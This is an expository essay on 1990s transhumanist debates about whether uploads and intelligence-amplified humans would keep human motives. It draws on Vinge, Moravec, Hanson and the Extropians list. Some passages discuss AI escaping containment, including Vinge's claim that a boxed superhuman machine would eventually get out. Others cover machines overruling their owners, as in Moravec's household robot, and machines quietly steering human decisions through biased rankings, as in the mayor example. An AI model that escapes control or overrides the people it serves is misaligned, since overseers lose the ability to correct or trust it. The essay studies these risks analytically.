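# The 1990s argument that uploads and amplified humans would inherit human motives

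## Uploads, amplified humans and the people who argued about them

In the 1990s a small circle of scientists, novelists and technology enthusiasts asked what minds far more capable than human ones would want. People usually pictured such a mind as a machine that engineers would build from scratch, a *designed mind* that might want anything at all. But somebody might instead copy a human brain into a computer, raise the intelligence of a living person, or bring up robots on human culture. Several writers of the period thought, or at least hoped, that minds with these human origins would still want roughly what humans want. Nobody wrote out the full argument, and its parts are scattered through essays, magazine interviews and posts to an e-mail list, often beside the same writer's doubts.

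### The routes to a superhuman mind

The best-known list of routes to superhuman intelligence comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, describes four. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as superhuman entities. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

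Of these, only the awakened computer leaves people out. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces *intelligence amplification*, or IA, to contrast it with AI, and he thought it was very likely the easier route. The term easily extends to drugs, surgery and genetics, and an *amplified human* is a living person whose intelligence has been raised by any of these means.

Vinge used *singularity* to mean the point at which minds smarter than humans take over from humans in driving progress. He argued that natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying things out in the world, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-ifs in their heads. In his view, a mind that ran what-ifs even faster would speed up progress again, and that progress could include creating still more intelligent minds, which would speed it up further. Vinge said he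 would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge did not claim the runaway as his own discovery. The statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge's first piece in print on the subject was a column in the magazine Omni in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his university web page. But he thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the machine's motives matter a great deal, and where they come from becomes a practical question.

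Vinge also distinguished *weak superhumanity* from *strong superhumanity*. The weak kind is a mind of human quality that thinks very fast. The strong kind involves something more than speed, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. The claim that a superhuman mind would keep human motives is much easier to defend for the weak kind, which differs from a person only in speed.

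### Uploading and the robot surgeon

Uploading became the favourite example of the people who took up Vinge's ideas, though it was not among his four routes. An *upload* is a mind run on a computer by modelling a particular person's brain in detail. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes three steps: scanning a brain closely enough, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to automatic microscopes; reconstructing the network of neurons from the scan and adding computational models of how each type of neuron behaves; and running the result on a powerful computer. If this succeeds, the original mind exists as software, "with memory and personality intact", and can live in a robot body or a virtual reality. Bostrom thus includes the preservation of personality in what he means by success, so a procedure that produced a clever mind with somebody else's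 desires would have failed by this standard.

The picture of uploading that people remembered was older, and came from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Life*, which Moravec (1989) adapted from the book, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and places a hand covered in microscopic machinery on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and detecting the pulses that pass among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture to write a program that models this layer. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two match almost perfectly.

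The patient then gets a push button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the normal signals of nearby neurons with the program's output, so a computer simulation temporarily stands in for a small part of the nervous system. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer of tissue, which no longer affects the rest. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The surgeon then lifts out the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient sees through the eyes of a new body.

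Moravec had thought of a simpler version of this as a schoolboy. Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec in *Wired*, that when a fellow pupil said no machine could be truly human, Moravec proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time with man-made parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. The version with the surgeon is harder to dismiss because the patient stays awake throughout and checks each step. But it is still a thought experiment, and it assumes that the surgeon completely understands the brain. The button also tests only a few moments of experience, which is a poor way to tell whether someone's loyalties have changed. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a web page that gave the operation its nickname, called it a "neat idea" and added that the complications "boggle the mind".

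People treated this as a matter for the next few decades mostly because of an estimate by Moravec. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the job of the retina, the best understood large piece of the human nervous system. The whole brain has some 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000, a compromise between the two figures, to get ten trillion instructions per second for a brain. Given how fast computing was getting cheaper, he expected a supercomputer to reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

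Vinge reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop on machine intelligence accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

People also disagreed about whether an upload would be conscious, and whether the person would survive the operation or only leave a copy behind. Bostrom notes that transhumanists themselves held different views. These questions are partly separate from the question of motives, because an upload's effect on others depends on how it behaves, whether or not it is conscious.

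### From *Mind Children* to the list disputes

*Mind Children* came out in October 1988. Its title is Moravec's name for intelligent robots, which he saw as humanity's cultural rather than genetic descendants. In the same year two men in California, Max More and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom Bell), published the first issue of a magazine called Extropy. More had grown up in Britain as Max O'Connor and studied at Oxford. According to a cover story in The Observer (1995), he then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy on personal identity, the problem of what makes someone the same person over time, and met Morrow there. The index in Reboil's *Extropy* shows that More reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue and that Moravec later contributed two pieces. The magazine had published 17 printed issues by 1996.

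The people who gathered around it called themselves Extropians. They were transhumanists, who saw present-day humans as an early phase of something and wanted technology to carry it further. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but Bostrom credits More with first defining it in the modern sense. Goertzel (2010), in *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More*, dates More's essay on transhumanism to 1990. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy. *Extropy Institute information*, a leaflet that More (1997) posted for newcomers, uses the word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth, among other good things. It describes Extropians as people who want to use technology to overcome the limits that genes, biology, psychology and culture place on human life. They hoped to become *posthuman*. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, defines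 a posthuman as a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer unambiguously human, and mentions enhanced uploads as one kind.

The members themselves disagreed about how political the movement was. In October 1997 Bostrom wrote that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism. More objected that the movement's Principles had never made libertarian ideas a defining part of it, and Bostrom (1997) apologised for the error. But in his history eight years later, Bostrom recalled "a clear libertarian flavor" in the early movement. More's leaflet tends to support him, since it offers the magazine's readers advice on abolishing income tax.

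More and Morrow also set up the Extropy Institute, which Bostrom dates to 1992 and the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates to 1990. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at its second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995. The Extropians e-mail list, which began in 1991, mattered more for the argument about motives. Bostrom, who was a regular participant and so not a neutral judge, thought that the best exchanges there were well ahead of anything in print, and that the quality of the rest "varied (putting it mildly)". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years, so a few of them are weak evidence of what "the Extropians" as a group believed about anything.

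Vinge presented his essay in March 1993. A year later, Extropy published *If Uploads Come First*, the decade's most careful study of uploads, by Robin Hanson, who afterwards became an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level artificial intelligence. By then Moravec's ideas had reached a wider public. Platt reports in his profile that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's concepts. Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, but added that he meant this as praise.

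In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the subject a more academic footing than the Extropians had. That September Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited, among them Moravec, More, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was still in his teens and already arguing for building a self-improving designed mind. Thirteen of them sent comments, Vinge answered them, and for two weeks anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

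Vinge had often called the world after the singularity "unknowable", and if that were literally true, it would be pointless to ask what its inhabitants would want. In his answer, Vinge fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list during the debate, said that this mostly satisfied him. The milder claim left room for argument about what such minds would be like, and in 1999 and 2000 people on the list argued over whether an uploaded person or a designed mind would be safer to trust with great power.

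### The argument as a chain

The case for inherited motives, pieced together from these writers, has four steps. First, a mind made by uploading or amplification starts from a particular brain or a living person, while a designed mind starts from an engineer's specification. Second, this human material carries human motives, meaning the desires, emotions, attachments and moral convictions that people have from evolution and upbringing. Third, those motives last through copying, growth and whatever competition the new minds face. Fourth, their persistence makes a very powerful mind tolerable to the people who have to live alongside it. Moravec's robots fit this pattern more loosely, since their human material is culture rather than a copied brain.

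No author of the period defended every link. Hanson gave good reasons to think that an upload would begin as the person it was copied from, but in the same essay he predicted that cheap copying would set human values evolving again. Vinge had hoped that IA would prove clearly safer than AI, but ended up unsure. Each link also needs its own test, because support for one lends little support to the next. A perfect copy of someone might want exactly what the original wanted on the first day and something quite different a year later. Human motives might also last forever and still be dangerous when combined with great power, as history suggests.

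## What "human motives" was taken to include

Everyone in this argument talked about human motives, desires or values, but few said which ones they meant. Some meant drives and emotions rooted in the body, others meant love and fairness, and Moravec mostly meant goals that a robot could acquire from people. A process that preserves one of these might easily lose another, so it matters which one a writer says would be inherited.

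### Broad and narrow definitions

Hanson was unusually explicit about what he meant by "values". A footnote to his 1994 essay defines them as "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." He listed resources, health, comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship as familiar examples, and gave a Darwinian explanation that wanting these things promoted population growth in the environments where our ancestors lived. He blamed the recent speed of change for cases where the same wants now hold growth back, as in the shrinking populations of Europe. He also mentioned the desire for children, which he thought might be the hardest value to change in an upload.

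The list is rather friendly. It omits envy, revenge and love of power, though the footnote covers them, and friendship is the only listed motive directed at other people. These omissions did not matter for Hanson's purpose, which was to predict how uploads would work, spend and multiply. But motives such as enjoyment of leisure are little help in judging whether an upload can be trusted.

Bostrom took a much narrower view of motives. In a February 1999 post to the Extropians list, he separated emotions from goals by imagining a cold but shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still knows that he wants to defeat the enemy. Bostrom called an agent's ultimate goals its fundamental values. On this usage, an upload could lose every emotion and keep its fundamental values, though most people would say it had lost the human part.

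Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. Bostrom held that fundamental values can change, but not by deliberate, rational choice, apart from one exotic exception. He added that calling a value fundamental does not make it so. Yudkowsky then asked whether fundamental values were simply "whatever values don't change". The question was fair, because if only values that survive count as fundamental, then fundamental values survive by definition, and we learn nothing about uploads from the claim that they do.

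### From hormones to upbringing

People were most tempted to leave behind the motives closest to the body. In November 1997 a contributor to the list, Alex Tseng, welcomed uploading as long as it removed the destructive, "reptilian" side of human nature. Anders Sandberg, who worked in neuroscience in Stockholm, replied that nobody can just delete the older parts of the brain, because motivation, attention and wakefulness depend on them. He thought people should try to refine those parts instead. Hanson had a similar worry about slightly flawed copies, and expected a brain model that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong to go mad or attempt suicide.

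Four days after Sandberg's post, Carl Feynman posted an inventory of the social motives to the list. He wrote that people have their instincts because those instincts were useful in the Stone Age, and that culture sorts them into "higher" and "lower". He counted love for spouses and children, fairness, and not hurting those who do not hurt you among the higher, and mob violence, rape and theft among the lower. Both sorts have the same origin, so a faithful scan of a brain would copy both. Feynman could imagine posthumans as saints, but also as beings with the powers of gods and "the morals of bacteria".

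Vinge's 1993 essay mentioned in passing that evolution taught humans to treat competition as deadly. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) traced what people find so unpleasant about evolution to animals' strong sense of where the self ends and others begin. Bacteria also compete and eat one another, but they swap genes, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. He thought business corporations were similar, because a failed firm's knowledge can survive elsewhere. If he was right, rivalry is deadly partly because competitors have fixed selves, and minds that could merge and divide might compete without that deadliness.

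Other people on the list wanted that fixed self to last. A contributor who signed himself den Otter argued in August 1999 that survival is "the basic prerequisite for everything else", and that a minimal selfishness is therefore indispensable. He meant his own survival, because he wanted to experience becoming posthuman himself, and a world improved by somebody else's upload was of little use to him. He also thought most people want a higher purpose in life, along with personal glory and procreation. Yudkowsky, who was arguing with him about whether selfishness or altruism is more rational, expected bonding, honour and love to disappear.

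Moravec's version does not depend on this biology. He told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from people, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". He also said that humans have a Stone Age brain, which evolution fitted to tribal villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, though they now live among millions of strangers. In an earlier post, from July 1997, Carl Feynman estimated that human motivations require about thirty thousand genes plus thousands of hours of dealing with the real world. On that estimate, upbringing would not be enough to give Moravec's robots human motives, because they would lack the genes.

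### What evolutionary psychology added

Much of this discussion drew on evolutionary psychology, then a new field. In January 1999, one contributor was urging others on the list to study it. *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration* (Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow, 1992) defines the field as psychology informed by evolutionary biology. The paper introduced *The Adapted Mind*, the book that won the field wide attention, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*.

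The central claim comes from a chapter of that book, *The psychological foundations of culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), which argued that the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each produced by natural selection to solve a particular kind of problem. Tooby and Cosmides were attacking the view that people are born with little more than a general ability to learn and that culture fills in the rest. Their favourite evidence, reported in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996), was that people are good at spotting someone who takes a benefit without giving what is required in return, even under unfamiliar rules. The same people do not spot violations that benefit nobody, or generous people who give what is required and then refuse the benefit. The pattern also appeared among villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening.

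Critics have long complained that evolutionary psychology's stories can't be tested, and a knack for catching cheats hardly proves that love has its own mechanism. But if the general picture is right, an upload would inherit all the mechanisms, including those no scientist had yet identified. A robot with only a general ability to learn could grow up in the same household and learn all about jealousy without ever being jealous. Evolutionary psychology therefore strengthens the case that uploads would inherit human motives, but weakens it for Moravec's mind children.

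It also offered two explanations of why anyone cares about anyone else. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how evolution could favour costly help to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Biologists call this *kin selection* and usually summarise it as *rb > c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A gene for helping a brother can therefore spread if he gains more than twice the cost, while a cousin must gain more than eight times the cost. Kin selection accounts for devotion to one's children, but it gives almost no reason to expect kindness to humanity at large, because a stranger's *r* is close to zero.

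The other explanation, *reciprocal altruism*, accounts for help between strangers. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how selection can favour helping someone unrelated who is likely to return the favour, provided that cheats lose out. He saw friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and guilt as the emotions that regulate this exchange in humans. The principle can also apply to other animals. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a later experiment in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could help one of two neighbouring pairs drive off an owl. Thirty went to the neighbours who had helped them before, two stayed at their nests, and none went to the neighbours who had refused to help.

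### When one side no longer needs the other

Reciprocity depends on both sides having something to offer. To see what happens when one side no longer does, suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bea, can do each other a favour every week. With each favour, the giver loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 3. Each keeps helping until the other refuses, then stops for good. After every week there is a 90 per cent chance that the arrangement will continue for another, so it lasts ten weeks on average.

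If Bea always helps, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 a week, or about 20 in all. If she refuses at the start, she gains 3 and then nothing more, so helping is better. In general, helping is worthwhile as long as the chance of another week is at least the loss from giving a favour divided by the gain from receiving one, which here is one third.

If Bea becomes an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than Ann, she can do for herself nearly everything Ann used to do for her. Ann's favour is then worth only 0.5 to Bea, but Bea still gives up 1 to help Ann. The ratio of what she gives up to what she gets back is now 2, and no probability is higher than 1. Bea therefore loses by helping, however long the two expect to know each other and even if Ann needs her more than ever.

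This outcome is not inevitable, because great ability may also make favours easier to do. If Bea gives up only 0.1 to help Ann, the ratio drops to 0.2 and the arrangement is worthwhile again. The result depends on whether helping gets easier as fast as the need for help falls. But once Ann has nothing to offer, Bea never recovers even the smallest loss.

Tooby and Cosmides found much the same problem among hunter-gatherers. Banks prefer to lend to people who do not need the money, and similarly, someone who is ill or injured is a poor investment for friends who expect a return. One protection is to be hard to replace. Friends may rescue a person whose modest help nobody else can provide, but desert a more generous one whose help is easy to find elsewhere. Tooby and Cosmides thought this might explain why people want others to value them as individuals and become jealous when a rival with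 similar gifts turns up. If so, some human rivalry has the same source as friendship. They were not writing about uploads, but in a world full of fast uploads, most ordinary people would be very easy to replace.

They also insisted that friendship does not feel like trading favors. People enjoy helping friends without thought of reward, and a friend who insists on repaying at once seems less of a friend. So if Bea was fond of Ann before the scan, she will probably not calculate whether the friendship still benefits her. The example shows that Bea no longer gains from her fondness, not that she will drop Ann. If time, editing or competition wore that fondness away, nothing in her dealings with Ann would restore it.

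In 1993, Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He thought it was a wonderful idea, but admitted that its payoff was very hard to state and that most of his friends did not believe in it.

### Four claims in the word "inherit"

The word "inherit" can combine three claims in the argument: that a new mind starts with human motives, that it keeps them, and that they are good motives to give to a very powerful mind. It can also include a fourth claim, which the argument leaves unstated, that these motives include care for ordinary humans.

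Bostrom gave a reason to expect a mind to keep the motives it starts with: an agent judges any proposed change by the values it already has. But he also gave a good counterexample, puberty, which changes what people want without their choosing it.

A mind can keep all its human motives and still care nothing for ordinary humans. A woman who uploads with her husband, children and closest friends could love them exactly as before and enjoy comfort and adventure with them. She would still have every motive on Hanson's list, but none of them would give her a reason to think about the people who stayed behind.

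Caring about people also does not make a powerful mind safe to live with. Moravec told Platt that a future household robot would explain to its owners why they should not do something they wanted to do, "because it loves you". He meant this as a selling point, but it is much less charming if the owner cannot overrule the robot.

Safety may not depend on uploads caring about humans. Hanson imagined short people revolting one night and killing all the tall people. He said this doesn't happen partly because the blond people might be next, and partly because short people are thoroughly mixed into society and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and thought it unwise to banish them to space or treat them as property. This advice is sensible and doesn't require uploads to be especially benevolent. But the comparison works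 best between groups that need each other about equally, and uploads could think a thousand times faster than ordinary people.

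## Amplifying people as a safer road to superhuman intelligence

Hanson wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, so that neither group could easily turn on the other. Intelligence amplification goes further, because ordinary people would themselves become the superhuman minds. Vinge turned to it partly because he thought the other ways of making superhuman intelligence safe would fail.

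Vinge did not believe anyone could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not believe anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up and use only its results, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would sooner or later find a way out. He thought building rules into the machine's mind was no better. Rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous one.

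Vinge wrote that people are still free to choose the conditions under which superhuman intelligence begins to develop. He compared this to starting an avalanche, since small things trigger even the largest one, but he admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious. The nudge he examined most closely was intelligence amplification (IA).

### The case for starting with people

Vinge argued that building on a person should be easier than starting from nothing, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Someone designing a mind from scratch must first understand what a mind is and then build a machine that does everything a mind does. Vinge was making a point about difficulty, but it also bears on motives. An engineer who improves a person's memory does not have to specify what that person should want, and so cannot get the specification wrong.

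Amplification also happens in small steps. Vinge thought it was already under way, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it, because every improvement in finding and sharing information adds to natural intelligence. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. After each step, there is still a functioning person who can judge whether the step was a good one, which nobody can guarantee after switching on a designed mind.

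He turned to biology for a precedent. Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind based on growing crystals. The second example is awkward for anyone who hopes that people will stay in charge, because if Cairns-Smith was right, the adjunct completely replaced the crystal-based life.

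The third attraction of IA was that people would themselves change and so take part in the most important event in their history, rather than watch a designed mind bring it about.

### What the projects leave to people

Vinge suggested several projects, most of which an ordinary computer science department could have started immediately. One was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. The person in such a team can leave the calculation to the program and still choose the move. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but he saw little work on what a human could do with such a program. He hoped team events would encourage intelligence amplification, as admitting computers to tournaments had encouraged chess programming.

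Another project concerned decision support, software that helps people such as managers make choices. Vinge complained that these systems were too much like oracles, because they gave users information but took little guidance from them. He wanted users to guide the program too, which would keep a person in control of the direction of the inquiry as well as the final choice.

Vinge also wanted to improve software for group work until a team could do more than its best members. The software might keep the group's attention on the task and separate each member's expertise from his or her ego. All the members of this "combination organism" are people, so all its wants come from people, but that leaves open whose wants they are. In the version of the essay for the NASA symposium, he added that he was thinking of working teams and not of political meetings, where such automation would just enforce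 the power of whoever made the rules.

Brain interfaces were the most ambitious of the four. Vinge thought that a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Surgeons might not have to place it precisely, because the brain would learn to use it. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require a detailed map of the visual system and an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could form with the electrodes already in place.

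At 100 bits per second, the link only carries messages, and all the motives are the stroke patient's. If anyone ever tried the embryo experiment with humans, which Vinge did not suggest, the child would never have had a human mind separate from the machine. The argument that IA begins with a complete set of human motives would therefore be much weaker for that child than for the patient.

### The hope and the admission

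Near the end of the essay, Vinge asked what people should wish for if they could design the singularity. His answer was "that humans themselves would become their own successors", and that their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and might even be allowed to feel like the masters of godlike slaves.

This is the essay's most hopeful passage about human motives, but it describes a wish, and the safeguard is rather weak. Successors who remember being ordinary might well be kinder for it. But people who grew up poor do not always sympathise with the poor, and some conclude that anybody could have escaped poverty as they did. Vinge himself doubted that a mind that had grown for long enough would feel much for the person it used to be.

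Vinge had hoped his discussion of IA "would yield some clearly safer approaches" to the singularity. To his regret, he was sure only that the proposals "should be considered" and that "they may give us more options". Some of them struck him as "a little scary on their face", because amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite that still had humanity's evolved aggression.

The admission is easy to miss because it follows a long list of enthusiastic suggestions. A reader who stopped at the list would think Vinge advocated IA as the safe road. In the symposium version, the sentence opens with "Originally", and Vinge mentions "looking back over these IA proposals", which sounds as though he lost confidence while writing them down.

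### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying intelligence was by then almost forty years old. Vinge's essay cites none of the three men who did most to develop it. They had the more modest aim of making people better at solving problems, and they did not claim that superhuman minds would be safe if they grew out of human ones.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argued in 1956 that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. He thought people could amplify their power of selection much as a crane uses energy from fuel to amplify its driver's power. For example, a person keeping a water bath at a steady temperature by hand might have to correct it 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, which is one *bit*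 of selection. If designing a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits, the owner gets back about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in.

Four years later, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a closer partnership between people and computers. Licklider, a psychologist, had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he then understood in seconds. He thought computers could do the plotting while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results.

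Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary. People would supply the motivations "at least in the early years", but machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, though he said it could be ten or 500. He also noted that in some large computer systems of the day, the operators were already there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing jobs that nobody had managed to automate.

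The fullest plan was *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), written by an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The computer calculates, for example, that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, then use their improved abilities to pursue the next ones. This is a smaller version of the runaway Vinge described, with a person involved at every step.

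Engelbart credited the term "intelligence amplifier" to Ashby and at first rejected it, because he wasn't trying to make anybody's brain more intelligent. He accepted it after deciding that the added intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods. He assumed that human purposes would direct this system, but he also suspected that tools shape how their users think. To see how, he tied a pencil to a brick, tried to write with it, and wondered what ideas a civilisation with only such pencils would have had.

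### When the machine does most of the deciding

The case for intelligence amplification (IA) as a safe road assumes that if people take part, human motives will govern the result. Ashby's water bath shows that people can govern a process while doing very little of it. The thermostat makes all 36,500 decisions a year, but it keeps the water exactly as warm as the owner wants. This works because the owner chose the temperature, can feel the water and can switch the system off.

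Harder problems take away some of these advantages. Suppose a mayor asks a machine how to rebuild the city's hospitals. The machine examines 10,000 plans and presents the three it ranks highest, and the mayor picks one. Choosing one plan from 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 (about 13.3) bits of selection. The mayor's choice among three supplies log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so the machine has done 88 per cent of the selecting.

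If the machine ranks plans just as the mayor would, his motives still govern the choice, as with the thermostat. But if it gives slightly less weight than he would to patients in the poorer districts, he may like all three plans it shows him and never see the one he would have preferred. To find that plan, he would have to go through the rejected ones himself, which is the work he used the machine to avoid. The city's hospitals then reflect somebody else's priorities, or nobody's, even though the mayor made the final decision.

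Vinge's symmetrical decision support would help, since the mayor could tell the machine what he cares about before it starts. It would help less with concerns he cannot put into words or would recognise only on seeing a plan that ignored them. The mayor would also be under pressure to stop checking the machine's recommendations. Vinge had argued that strict rules make a machine less able and that competition favours machines without them. A human who insists on understanding every recommendation similarly slows a team down, so Vinge's argument also counts against his own proposal.

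Chess has since provided a test of how long people remain useful in human-machine teams. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, such teams outplayed both the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, which supports Vinge's hunch about chess. But their advantage has shrunk. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players may legally consult programs. In a gloomy article about it, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalled that he could once win by finding strong moves that the programs of the time had missed. In the world final he had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

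The many draws partly reflect how well both sides now play, and Edwards still won the title. He thought slow manoeuvring in fixed positions might be the main hope left to humans. Even so, chess is a favourable case for human control because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a program that takes over every decision still pursues the player's goal. A mayor whose machine takes over every decision cannot be sure that it is pursuing the mayor's goals.

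### Vinge's case in 2005

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a set of conference notes, Vinge's case for IA put more emphasis on the speed of the transition. His list of paths to superhuman intelligence was much the same as in 1993. He added networks of small devices spread through the physical world, but still did not include uploading. In a *soft takeoff* the transition takes years, while in a *hard takeoff* it might take less than 100 hours and arrive without obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

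Intelligence amplification appealed to Vinge because thousands of researchers were already working on it, it might let them keep up as events accelerated, and, together with the internet, it could bring in very large numbers of thoughtful people. He conceded that it might not slow the transition at all, but thought it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control". In the notes, he does not mention successors who remember their roots. The notes are brief, so the omission may mean little, but he argues there that people could follow and influence events, which would hold even if amplification changed what people want.

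He accepted a friend's objection that evolved humans might prove more destructive than designed machines, and he offered two remedies. First, governments and others should encourage public research on IA, since nobody can ban secret military research on it. Second, as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole is already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom". Both are sensible answers to the danger of a small amplified elite. They help less in the mayor's case, because consulting more mayors will not remove a slight bias if every city's machine shares it.

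Vinge expressed a similar view in a 2008 interview, which Orban recounts in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said that if the transition took years, people could do much to shape the outcome and might use the time to amplify their own intelligence. In a takeoff of less than 100 hours, they would hardly have time to begin.

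## Why an upload would begin as the person who was copied

Amplification adds to a living person, who already has human motives. Uploading leaves none of the original brain in use, so anyone who expects the motives to carry over has to explain why. Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the Extropians list, made it a matter of definition by thinking of an upload as "the digital continuation of a 'meat' personality". Hanson quoted him in a post of September 1996.

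Hanson had already argued in his 1994 essay that people might well copy a mind before they could design one. After nine years of AI research, he had the impression that designing a mind might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. He began work on the question over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year as a graduate student in economics, according to the record of a 2006 debate between him and the bioethicist James Hughes.

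### The porting argument

Hanson did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each has a limited range of internal states and of ways to affect the others.
2. Researchers can learn how each kind of unit behaves without understanding how the brain as a whole is organised.
3. They can take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.
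4. A computer model that combines these records with good enough models of the units will respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain.
5. The original brain's responses depended on what that person wanted.
6. The upload will therefore begin by acting on the same wants.

Hanson stated the first four. The last two are implicit in his economics, where he assumes that a lawyer's upload will decide about wages and copies according to the lawyer's preferences.

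He compared the process to *porting* software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. Suppose a company has an old payroll program that rounds holiday pay down, and nobody remembers why. A programmer who knows its programming language can translate it line by line, and it will still round holiday pay down on the new machine. A programmer who rewrote it from scratch would have to choose a rule, and might choose a different one. In an upload, the brain's units correspond to the language and the person to the program. The people doing the translation carry over her kindness and her grudges without knowing how either works.

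Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Hanson defended it by pointing out that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states are stable against small disturbances. Stability matters because no model is perfect. People remain recognisably themselves after a strong coffee or a bad night's sleep, so a model with errors of about that size might still produce the same person. Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important role in the brain, which would undermine the argument, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely.

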